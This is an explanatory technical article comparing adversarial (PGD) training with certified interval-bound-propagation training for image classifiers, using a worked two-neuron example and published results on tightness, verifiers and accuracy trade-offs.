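# Trade-offs between adversarial training and certified robustness training for neural networks

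## Estimating the worst-case loss by attack and by interval bounds

Changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Researchers train networks to withstand these altered images, called adversarial examples, in two main ways. Adversarial training attacks the network at every step and fits it to the altered inputs that the attack finds. Certified training computes limits on the network's output for any allowed change to the input and fits the network to those limits, in the hope that it can later be proved robust. Adversarially trained networks tend to be more accurate and to resist known attacks well, but attempts to prove them robust mostly fail. Networks trained on computed limits are easier to prove robust but less accurate. Both methods aim to reduce the highest loss that any allowed change can cause, which attacks underestimate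 and bounds overestimate.

### The worst case over a region

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values scaled between 0 and 1) and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The network alternates linear layers with simple nonlinear functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. The most common nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A neuron is on when the input to its ReLU is positive and off otherwise.

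The perturbation region of x contains every input x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual choices are ε = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, or two and eight steps on a pixel's 0-to-255 brightness scale. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, they are 0.1 and 0.3. This per-pixel limit is a convention, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) adopted in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* as a common proxy because "imperceptible" is hard to define formally. A network that is robust in this sense may still fail on a rotated or blurred picture.

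For each wrong class i, the score gap gᵢ is that class's score minus the score of the right class t. The network classifies an input correctly when every gap is negative, and it is robust at x when every gap stays negative throughout the perturbation region. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, depends on the scores only through these gaps:

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(gᵢ)), with the sum running over all wrong classes i

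The loss rises whenever any gap rises. If the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the exponentials add up to less than 1, so every gap is negative and the classification is correct.

Ordinary training minimises the average of L over clean inputs. For robust training, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, nested a maximum inside that minimum, a form that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

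min over θ of E [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(x′, t; θ) ]

Here θ stands for all the weights, B(x) for the perturbation region and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss. If it is close to zero for an example, no allowed change to that example makes the network misclassify it, including changes found by future attacks.

A network small enough to solve by hand shows what the inner maximum involves. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and a single wrong class:

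h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score gap = h₁ + h₂ − 2.5

The clean input is (0, 0) and ε = 1, so the perturbation region is the square in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. At the clean input both neurons output 0, the gap is −2.5 and the loss is ln(1 + exp(−2.5)) = 0.079.

The worst case can be found by checking each combination of on and off states for the two neurons. With both neurons off, the gap is −2.5. With only h₁ on, it equals x₁ + x₂ − 2.5, which is at most −0.5, at the corner (1, 1). With only h₂ on, it equals x₁ − x₂ − 2.5, which is also at most −0.5, at (1, −1). With both on, x₂ cancels and the gap is 2x₁ − 2.5, which reaches −0.5 along the whole edge x₁ = 1. The true worst gap is therefore −0.5 and the worst-case loss is 0.474. The network is robust at this input because the gap stays at least 0.5 below zero.

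### Why the exact maximum is out of reach

Two neurons gave four cases, and a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed this out in *Reluplex*, where even the small aircraft collision-avoidance networks they studied had 300 ReLUs each. They also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable on every instance as the networks grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

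A construction in Soltanalian (2026), *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows why the exact maximum is hard to compute. It uses the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is to divide a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by lines, into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each point. For each line between points i and j, it has two neurons, ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) and ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), whose sum is |xᵢ − xⱼ|, and the output adds these sums over all the lines. The output is convex in each input when the others are fixed, so it reaches its maximum over the box at a point where every input is 0 or 1. Those values divide the points into two groups, and the output is the number of lines between them. A fast way to find the highest output of such a network, which has only one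 hidden layer, would therefore also solve maximum cut.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that the problem remains hard over any set of inputs that contains an open set, however small, even for networks with two layers and one output. Approximation can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate of the smallest harmful change to within a factor of about ln n, for n neurons, when the region limits the total change across all coordinates instead of the change to each one. Soltanalian showed, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that even after random noise is added to every weight, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, so the hardness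 is not confined to networks with finely balanced weights.

These results all concern worst-case networks, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that trained networks are usually hard. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during a search. For training, though, the time per example matters more than the asymptotics, because the maximum must be recomputed for every example at every step as the weights change. In 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues reported that the exact computation could take several hours or longer for a single example on networks with a few hundred hidden neurons. Verification programs are now far faster, but they still fail to reach an answer on some single images after a quarter of an hour, so training has to use estimates.

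### Searching for the worst input: projected gradient descent

Without ReLUs, the worst-case loss could be computed exactly. The gap would be a weighted sum of the inputs, and moving each coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign would raise the gap by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, the largest increase possible within the region. The fast gradient sign method applies this rule to real networks by treating the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as the list of weights and taking a single step of size ε. This step is the best one only if the network behaves like a linear function across the whole region.

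Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh after each one. The attack proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a starting point x′₀ at random in the perturbation region.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a step size η in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Put any coordinate that has left the region back on its edge. This is the projection, written Π.
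5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then start again from other random points if time allows, and keep the input with the highest loss.

The update in steps 2 to 4 is

x′ₖ₊₁ = Π[ x′ₖ + η · sign(∇L(x′ₖ, t)) ]

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the input. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, because the procedure is gradient descent on the negative loss.)

On the small network, the attack starts at (0.2, 0.1) with η = 0.25. Both neurons are on, since 0.2 + 0.1 and 0.2 − 0.1 are positive. The gap therefore rises with x₁ and does not depend on x₂, so the sign of the gradient is (1, 0). Three steps take x₁ to 0.45, 0.7 and 0.95. A fourth would take it to 1.2, but the projection sets it to 1. The attack ends at (1, 0.1) with h₁ = 1.1, h₂ = 0.9 and a gap of −0.5, which is the true worst case.

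If the attack instead starts at (−0.5, −0.2), the sums entering the neurons are −0.7 and −0.3, so both neurons output 0 and still do after any small change to the input. The gradient and its sign are therefore zero, and the point never moves, however many steps the attack takes. The run returns a gap of −2.5 and a loss of 0.079, the same values as at the clean input. This underestimate does no harm here because the network is robust anyway. If the formula for the gap had 1.5 in place of 2.5, the true worst gap would be +0.5, a misclassification, but the stuck run would still return −1.5, a correct classification.

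The flat part covers a quarter of the square, and a run from almost anywhere else reaches the maximum if it has enough steps. Ten independent random starts would all fail only about once in a million attempts. Restarts add little compute when testing a finished network but a lot during training, where each extra step requires another forward and backward pass. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) uses a single gradient-sign step from a random start for training in most of its experiments.

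The evidence on whether attacks come close to the maximum loss on real networks is mixed. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart from one another, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. They conceded that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist. Their experiment could not have ruled these out, because it compared gradient-based runs only with one another.

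*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) gives an example of an attack missing an adversarial input in a small convolutional network. A PGD attack with 200 steps and ten restarts at ε = 0.1 failed to change the network's classification of an image of an eight. An exhaustive search then found an input in the same region that the network classified as a two. The example shows that such misses occur in trained networks as well as contrived ones, but one image does not show how common they are.

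### Bounding every output: interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs no search. It starts with an interval for each input coordinate, from x − ε to x + ε, and works out for each layer in turn an interval that is certain to contain every value each neuron can take. Geometrically, the intervals for one layer form a box. It is convenient to describe a box by its centre x and its radius δ, the half-width in each coordinate. A linear layer then turns it into a box with

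centre Wx + b and radius |W|δ

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The reasoning is the same as for a linear gap. A weighted sum is highest when each input sits at whichever end of its interval matches the sign of its weight, so the sum can exceed its central value by the absolute weights times the radii, and it can fall short by the same amount.

A ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so it only needs to be applied to the two ends of the interval. With l = x − δ and u = x + δ, the new interval runs from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Its centre is half the sum of these two numbers, and its radius is half their difference. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole calculation takes about as much compute as two ordinary forward passes, which made it fast enough to use at every training step.

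On the small network, the input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). Every entry of the weight matrix has absolute value 1, so the input to each of the two neurons has centre 0 and radius 2, giving the interval from −2 to 2. After the ReLU, each interval runs from 0 to 2. The score gap is the sum of the two neurons' outputs minus 2.5, so IBP bounds it between −2.5 and 1.5. Because the upper bound is positive, IBP cannot rule out a misclassification and fails to certify the network, which is in fact robust. The corresponding loss is ln(1 + exp(1.5)) = 1.701, more than three times the true worst-case loss.

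The interval for each hidden neuron is tight, since h₁ reaches 2 at the input (1, 1) and h₂ reaches 2 at (1, −1). The error arises in the last layer, which adds these two maxima as though one input could produce both, even though the first requires x₂ = 1 and the second x₂ = −1. A box holds only one interval per neuron, so it cannot express this dependence. The pairs (h₁, h₂) that the network can produce fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), on which h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2. The IBP box is the square from 0 to 2 in both directions, and its corner (2, 2), which no input can reach, produces the bound of +1.5.

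IBP can be exact when no such link exists. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the example y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. With only one hidden neuron, no two neurons have to vary together, and IBP's interval for y, from 0 to 2, is the true range. Real networks have many neurons that share inputs, which makes the intervals too wide, and the excess width passes from layer to layer. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network much like the small one above, where the true worst gap is −0.3 but the IBP bound is +0.6.

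Interval bounds lose precision because they draw a new box after every layer. A single box around the final score gaps would be enough to decide robustness exactly. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that a continuous classifier is robust on a region exactly when the smallest box around all its reachable score gaps lies entirely below zero.

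Part of this looseness is easy to remove. Suppose the wrong class has score h and the right class has score h + 1, with h between 0 and 2. The gap is always −1, but bounding the two scores separately allows the wrong score to be 2 while the right one is 1, for a gap of +1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction into the last linear layer, so that h cancels before IBP bounds the gap. The formula for the small network already has this form.

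Cross-entropy rises with every gap, so inserting the upper bound for each gap gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With more than two classes, this step can loosen the bound further, because the gaps of different wrong classes may peak at different inputs, while the formula sets them all to their highest values at once.

### Verifiers and the three accuracies

IBP can also serve as a verifier, a program that tries to prove robustness after training. It is sound, meaning its bound never falls below the true worst case, so a negative upper bound on every gap proves robustness. It is also incomplete, because a positive upper bound doesn't show whether the network is robust, as happened with the small network. An attack can show that a network is not robust by finding an input that fools it, but a failed attack proves nothing. A complete verifier can settle every case if it has enough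 time.

Most complete verifiers today use branch and bound, which *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) presented as a common framework for several earlier methods. The verifier first computes an upper bound on the gap over the whole region. If the bound is negative, the proof is finished. If an attack finds an input with a positive gap, that input disproves robustness. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts, computes a new bound for each, discards those with negative bounds and keeps splitting the rest.

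The verifier can split on whether a neuron is on or off. In the small network, suppose it splits on h₁ first. With h₁ off, the gap is h₂ − 2.5, which the interval for h₂ bounds by −0.5. With h₁ on, the intervals still allow both neurons to reach 2, so the verifier has to split on h₂ as well. If h₂ is off, the gap is x₁ + x₂ − 2.5, which is again at most −0.5. If both neurons are on, the network is linear, and merging its two layers gives a gap of 2x₁ − 2.5, which is also at most −0.5. The bound is negative in all three parts, which completes the proof that IBP alone could not give.

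The alternative is to split the inputs. Cutting the range of x₂ into strips of width w lowers the IBP bound to w − 0.5. The bound is +0.5 for strips of width 1, 0 for width 0.5, and negative for width 0.25, which requires eight strips, whereas splitting neurons required three parts. An image has thousands of inputs to cut, and Bunel and colleagues found that input splitting took too much computation or was ineffective on such problems, so they developed a better way of choosing neurons to split.

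Tests of a classifier report three numbers. Natural accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly when they are unaltered. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that no allowed change can cause an error. The true share of robust inputs lies between certified and adversarial accuracy, and the gap between them is the remaining uncertainty about that share.

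The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy varies widely with the kind of training. In the CTBENCH experiments on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a network trained with PGD had a natural accuracy of 88.67%, an adversarial accuracy of 72.41% and a certified accuracy of about 0%. A network trained with IBP had 67.49%, 56.10% and 55.99%. The true share of robust images is therefore known to within about a tenth of a percentage point for the IBP network, but could be almost anything up to 72% for the PGD network. The PGD network's certified accuracy is based on only the first ten test images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds each. Many of those images may well be robust even though the verifier found no proof.

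Even for networks trained to be provably robust, certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) provides the latest evidence, from an annual competition between verifiers. The strongest tools run branch and bound on graphics processors and replace boxes with linear bounds, which keep some of the dependencies between neurons that boxes lose. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained with a mix of adversarial and interval losses. The eventual winner, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about these networks and left 2,994 (about 5%) undecided.

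Undecided images can change which of two networks ranks higher. One CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of the images undecided. A wider version had 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. If every undecided image were robust, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, and the wider network would rank higher. Certified accuracy counts only the images the verifier could prove robust, so the network with the lower figure may still be the more robust one.

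Verifiers also contain bugs. The competition counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, one of its leading tools, and one for α,β-CROWN. It now includes tasks with counterexamples deliberately made hard for PGD to find, to catch verifiers that claim to have proved something false.

### Two objectives on either side of the worst case

Adversarial training puts the result of the attack in place of the inner maximum. Writing x′ₐ for the input that the attack returns, it solves

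min over θ of E [ L(x′ₐ, t; θ) ]

Each training step runs the attack, then updates the weights on x′ₐ as if it were an ordinary training image. Since x′ₐ is in the perturbation region, its loss cannot exceed the highest loss in the region.

Certified training in its original form puts the interval bounds in the same place. Writing ūᵢ for the IBP upper bound on the gap of class i, it solves

min over θ of E [ ln(1 + Σ exp(ūᵢ)) ]

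and this loss cannot be lower than the worst case. For any network and any input, then,

loss at the attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from the interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues found that minimising the interval loss naively made training unstable. They raise ε slowly from 0 and lower the weight on the ordinary loss for clean inputs from 1 at the start of training to 0.5 at the end.

A method's approximation error is the loss it trains on minus the true worst-case loss, so it is negative for an underestimate and positive for an overestimate. The values for the small network are as follows.

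| Estimate | Score gap | Loss | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True worst case | −0.5 | 0.474 | 0 |
| PGD from (0.2, 0.1) | −0.5 | 0.474 | 0 |
| PGD from (−0.5, −0.2) | −2.5 | 0.079 | −0.395 |
| IBP | +1.5 | 1.701 | +1.227 |

An interval loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.693 certifies the example, because every upper bound must then be negative. An adversarial loss below 0.693 shows only that this particular attack failed. Both PGD runs in the table fall below it, although one of them never moved. The errors in both estimates depend on the weights, so an optimiser can lower either loss by changing the error as well as by making the network more robust.

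## How approximation error changes the trained network

A constant approximation error would do no harm in training, because it would not move the minimum of the loss. The actual errors change with the weights, so training minimises

worst-case loss + approximation error

and every update follows the gradient of this sum. With interval bounds the error is never negative, so it acts as a penalty on networks whose bounds are loose. A term that steers training towards some networks for reasons other than their fit to the data is a regulariser, and the textbook example is a penalty on large weights. The interval error is a regulariser that comes as a side effect of the bounds. If it constrains the network more than robustness requires, the result is over-regularisation, and accuracy falls.

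Adversarial training estimates the worst-case loss with an attack, which can underestimate that loss but never overestimate it. This error lowers the training loss of networks on which the attack does badly. Nothing in the loss favours networks that are easy to prove robust.

### An accuracy term and a robustness term

The IBP interval for the score gap of a wrong class i has a centre cᵢ and a radius rᵢ, and its upper end is cᵢ + rᵢ. The interval loss is therefore

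L = ln(1 + Σ exp(cᵢ + rᵢ))

Let m be the largest of the sums cᵢ + rᵢ, and let n be the number of classes. One term inside the logarithm is exp(m), so L is greater than m. Each of the n − 1 exponentials is at most exp(m), and if m is positive, the 1 is smaller than exp(m) as well. The whole expression is then less than n·exp(m), which gives

m < L < m + ln n

With ten classes, ln n is 2.3. For an example that IBP is far from certifying, m is large and the loss is roughly m. Such examples dominate the average, which is why Müller and colleagues treat the loss as the sum of an accuracy term, c, and a robustness term, r.

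The name "accuracy term" fits because the centre usually equals the gap that the network computes for the input in the middle of the box. A linear layer transforms the centre exactly as it would a single input, and so does a ReLU that stays on or stays off across the whole box. An unstable ReLU, which is on for some inputs in the region and off for others, shifts the centre upward. If its input runs from l to u, with l negative and u positive, its output runs from 0 to u, and the centre is too high by half of u or half of |l|, whichever is smaller. In the small network of the previous section, both neurons have the input interval −2 to 2, so each centre moves up by 1. The gap interval is then centred on −0.5, although the gap at the clean input is −2.5. Müller and colleagues neglect this shift because unstable ReLUs are rare in networks that certified training has produced. In other networks,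 the "accuracy" term includes part of the interval error.

Removing the ReLUs from the small network makes the split exact. The gap becomes (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 2.5, which simplifies to 2x₁ − 2.5. IBP computes a centre of −2.5 and a radius of 4, so its upper bound is +1.5. The true radius is 2, and the true worst gap is −0.5.

The ordinary loss and the interval loss push the weights in different directions. Suppose an update doubles all of this network's scores. The clean gap goes from −2.5 to −5, and the ordinary loss falls from 0.079 to 0.007. The upper bound goes from +1.5 to +3, and the interval loss rises from 1.70 to 3.05. As long as an example remains uncertified, the interval loss favours smaller scores and less confident predictions, while the ordinary loss favours larger scores. The conflict also affects which features a network can use. Müller and colleagues point out that local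 robustness requires a network to ignore fine, rapidly varying detail in the input, and such detail often helps it to classify clean images.

They measured the conflict on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 by comparing gradients. For a network trained with IBP, the gradient of the interval loss had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with the gradient of the clean loss and 0.80 with that of the adversarial loss, where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction. For a network trained on boxes with one-twentieth of the radius, the similarities were 0.81 and 0.91, respectively. Each figure comes from a single network.

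Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran an automated search over the training settings of several methods, with 300 trials for each method on each benchmark. Every method produced a Pareto front, a set of networks in which higher natural accuracy always comes with lower certified accuracy. IBP gave better combinations of the two when the clean loss was weighted more heavily, and for longer, than in earlier work, so part of the accuracy loss in earlier IBP studies came from their choice of weighting. The trade-off remained under every weighting the search tried.

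### Tightness: how much of the radius is real

The robustness term r contains both the true sensitivity of the network and the excess that IBP adds. Mao and colleagues, in their study of IBP training, separated the two for linear networks, which have several weight matrices but no ReLUs. The authors have since checked all their proofs by computer in the proof assistant Lean. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the smallest box around the true outputs and the IBP box have the same centre but different radii:

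best radius = |W₂W₁|ε

IBP radius = |W₂||W₁|ε

The best radius is computed from the product of the weight matrices, in which positive and negative contributions can cancel. IBP takes the absolute value of each matrix before multiplying, so nothing cancels. In the small network without ReLUs, W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W₂ is (1, 1). The product W₂W₁ is (2, 0), so with ε = 1 the best radius is 2. The product of the absolute values is (2, 2), so the IBP radius is 4. The excess comes entirely from x₂, which has no effect on the output.

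Propagation tightness is the best radius divided by the IBP radius, here 2/4 = 0.5. It is 1 when the two radii are equal and near 0 when the IBP radius is much larger. Multiplying all the weights by a constant scales both radii by the same factor without changing the tightness, so a network can have small boxes that are still very loose.

Over-regularisation removes weaker features, and tightness sets the cutoff. Consider a pixel that on average lowers the wrong class's gap by a for each unit of weight on it. Each unit improves the accuracy term by a and worsens the true robustness term by ε, so a network trained on the true worst case would use the pixel if a is greater than ε. If tightness is the same for all pixels, the interval loss worsens by ε divided by the tightness, so a network trained on that loss uses the pixel only if a exceeds this larger number. At a tightness of 0.5, a feature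 has to be twice as strong as robustness requires. Features weaker than that disappear from the network even if no allowed change could have reversed them.

An optimiser can sometimes remove the excess without changing the function. If both hidden neurons of the linear example compute x₁, the output is still 2x₁ − 2.5, but the IBP radius is now 2 and the bound is −0.5, so IBP can certify it. The effect on accuracy depends on how many functions can be rewritten in this way.

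### Propagation invariance and its price

Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if the IBP box equals the best box for every input box. A two-layer linear network has this property exactly when, for each input neuron and output neuron, all the paths between them have the same sign. A path's sign is the sign of the product of its two weights, and a zero product counts as either sign. Networks whose weights are all positive or zero meet the condition trivially, but they are weak. The original example fails it because x₂ reaches the output through one path with product +1 and one with product −1.

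If all the weights are nonzero, the condition severely limits what the network can compute. For any two inputs, two outputs and one hidden neuron, the product of the four path products is positive because each of the four weights appears in it twice. In an invariant network, every path product has the same sign as the corresponding entry of W₂W₁, so the four corresponding entries also have a positive product, and any three of their signs determine the fourth. In a d × d matrix, the signs in one row and one column can therefore be chosen freely, and these 2d − 1 signs determine the rest. This leaves 19 of 100 signs free for d = 10 and 999 of 250,000 for d = 500.

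A simple function outside the permitted set has the two outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The product of its four coefficients is negative, so no two-layer linear network with nonzero weights can compute it and have exact IBP bounds. Zero weights make exact bounds possible. If the first layer copies each input to its own hidden neuron, nothing cancels, and the second layer's weights can have any signs. This requires at least as many hidden neurons as inputs and makes the first layer redundant.

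With more layers, more paths have to agree in sign, so the condition becomes stricter. The interval penalty pushes real networks towards this condition, but they do not meet it exactly.

### Width and depth

Before training, wide and deep networks have very loose bounds. In a two-layer linear network with random weights, the combined weight from an input to an output is a sum of d products, one for each hidden neuron, and about half of them are negative. Because the products partly cancel, the size of their sum grows only like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. Mao and colleagues derive the exact ratio of the expected radii, which for large d is close to

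tightness ≈ √(π / 2d)

For 500 hidden neurons, the width of the second-to-last layer in CNN7 (the standard seven-layer convolutional test network), this gives 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. ReLUs reduce the excess a little because about half the neurons are off and contribute no width, which raises the 0.056 by a factor of roughly √2.

The loss of tightness compounds with depth. A random linear network with L layers has a tightness of at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. With six layers and 500 neurons in each hidden layer, tightness is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Changing the scale of the initial weights does not affect tightness.

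After training, width and depth have different effects. Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and counted the training images that IBP could certify. This count measures how well a network can fit the data under the interval penalty. It peaked at seven layers and then fell, although deeper networks have more capacity and should fit better. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose. The researchers interpreted the rise as stronger regularisation. Deeper networks may also be harder to optimise for other reasons, which this experiment did not separate.

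Widening CNN7 from half to 16 times its usual width steadily raised the share of certified training images, though by less each time, while tightness fell only gradually. The gains on test images were modest. Doubling the width raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% at ε = 2/255 but lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at ε = 8/255. The effect was far larger in a fully connected network with six hidden layers on MNIST, where going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89% and lowered tightness from 0.871 to 0.803.

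Width therefore makes bounds looser at initialisation but networks better after training. A calculation on a linear bottleneck helps explain the improvement. Suppose the data have d coordinates but vary in only k directions. A layer with k neurons can compress each point and the next layer can restore it exactly, but a box grows in the process. For a random orientation of the k directions and large d, IBP widens the box by a factor of about 0.64k, and even the best possible box grows by about √(0.64k). For k = 100, these factors are 64 and 8. If the hidden layer is as wide as the input, it can copy the input, and the box does not grow.

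### What interval training does to tightness

The interval loss equals the clean loss plus an extra amount due to the box. Mao and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a small gradient step that reduces this extra amount cannot, to first order, reduce tightness. The network must be linear with the same tightness for every pair of input and output, and the IBP radius must respond to changes in the weights far more strongly, in relative terms, than the true radius does. If the true box grows by a factor of up to 10 from input to output, a response 41 times as strong is enough. These conditions are demanding, so for real networks the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

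Those measurements use a local version of tightness, which fixes every ReLU in its state at the clean input and treats the network as linear. On small three-layer networks, the local version came close to the exact value, with an average error on MNIST of at most 0.5% for perturbations up to 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1. The table below shows how tightness and accuracy varied with the training method on one four-layer network for CIFAR-10. Besides PGD and IBP, it includes COLT, which runs attacks inside over-approximated regions at the hidden layers, and IBP-R, which adds a mild interval-based penalty on unstable ReLUs to adversarial training.

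| Training | ε | Natural accuracy (%) | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2 | 0.001 | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4 | 0.009 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2 | 0.033 | 62.0 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3 | 0.007 | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

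Natural accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. At ε = 2/255, COLT and IBP-R also have higher certified accuracy than IBP, by about ten percentage points, although their networks are less than a twentieth as tight. A strong verifier can prove their robustness without exact interval bounds, so most of IBP's constraint on its network was unnecessary. At ε = 8/255, IBP has the highest certified accuracy, and its constraint is worth the loss in natural accuracy. The accuracies of COLT and IBP-R come from the original publications, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little.

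The CTBENCH study found the same division among certified training methods tuned for the study. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy. At the larger radii there was no clear relation, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy. Tightness also depends on the size of the box that training propagates.

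### Networks trained only on attacks

The adversarial loss does not depend on whether a neuron could switch elsewhere in the region. Müller and colleagues counted ReLU states in networks trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, averaging over all layers and test images. They used interval bounds for the states across the whole region.

| Training | On at the clean input (%) | On throughout the region (%) | Off throughout the region (%) | Unstable (%) |
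|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2 | 25.6 | 73.2 | 1.18 |
| PGD | 36.5 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 65.5 |

The IBP network has almost no unstable neurons, but it also has fewer active ones. A neuron that is off across the whole region outputs exactly 0, so it adds no width to the boxes in later layers. Turning neurons off is therefore an easy way to reduce the robustness term, but it reduces the network's capacity. The PGD network keeps more of its neurons active at clean inputs, but interval bounds can determine for only about a third of them whether they stay on or off across the region.

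Unstable neurons make a proof computationally demanding. A neuron that stays on or stays off across the region is linear there, so a verifier can treat it exactly. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a verifier that uses this by running IBP first and computing more demanding linear bounds only for the neurons that IBP leaves unstable.

For an unstable neuron, an incomplete verifier has to over-approximate the output. Suppose the input runs from −2 to 2. Plotting the output against the input gives a bent line. The IBP box around that line is 4 wide and 2 high, so its area is 8. The tightest convex shape, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) contrasts with the box, is a triangle with an area of 2. Its upper edge limits the output to at most half the input plus 1. Using this edge for both neurons of the small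 network gives an upper bound on the gap of x₁ − 0.5, which is +0.5 at worst. This is tighter than IBP's +1.5 but still too loose for a proof.

A complete verifier removes the remaining approximation error by splitting unstable neurons, and u of them can produce up to 2ᵘ cases. The number of unstable neurons therefore affects the difficulty of verification more than the size of the network does. For example, a network with 1,000 ReLUs of which 100 need splitting will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need splitting (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018, *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*).

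In their early experiments, provable robustness changed greatly while accuracy hardly changed. They trained a small MNIST network on attacks at ε = 0.1. Its natural accuracy was 99.17%, and the verifier of the time, given an hour per image, proved it robust on 19% of images. Adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero, raised this to 82.17% with only two minutes per image. Deleting the smallest remaining weights and some of the ReLUs raised it further to 91.58%, with a natural accuracy of 98.94%. The 19% covers only the first 100 test images because the rest would have taken too long, and these changes may have made the network more robust as well as easier to verify. Still, the average time per image fell from 2,970 seconds to 6.4, which suggests that the first network's low figure was due in large part to how long the proofs took.

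They then attacked instability directly by adding to the training loss, for every ReLU with input bounds l and u, the term

−tanh(1 + l·u)

The product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. The loss term is close to +1 for bounds of −2 and 2 and close to −1 for bounds of 1 and 3, so lowering the loss pushes neurons towards a fixed state. Verification became another 4 to 13 times faster. The method deliberately does what IBP does as a side effect, and it relies on adversarial training for robustness.

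Stability penalties have not replaced interval bounds in training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes IBP as the preferred method for computing training bounds and says tighter bounds are reserved for complete verifiers.

### Fragmentation and idle neurons

The 65.5% in the table is an upper limit on the share of unstable neurons in the PGD network. Interval bounds never miss an unstable neuron, but when they are loose they also count many neurons that never switch. Xiao and colleagues found that simple interval arithmetic overcounted the unstable ReLUs in the third layer of their MNIST networks by 128.5%.

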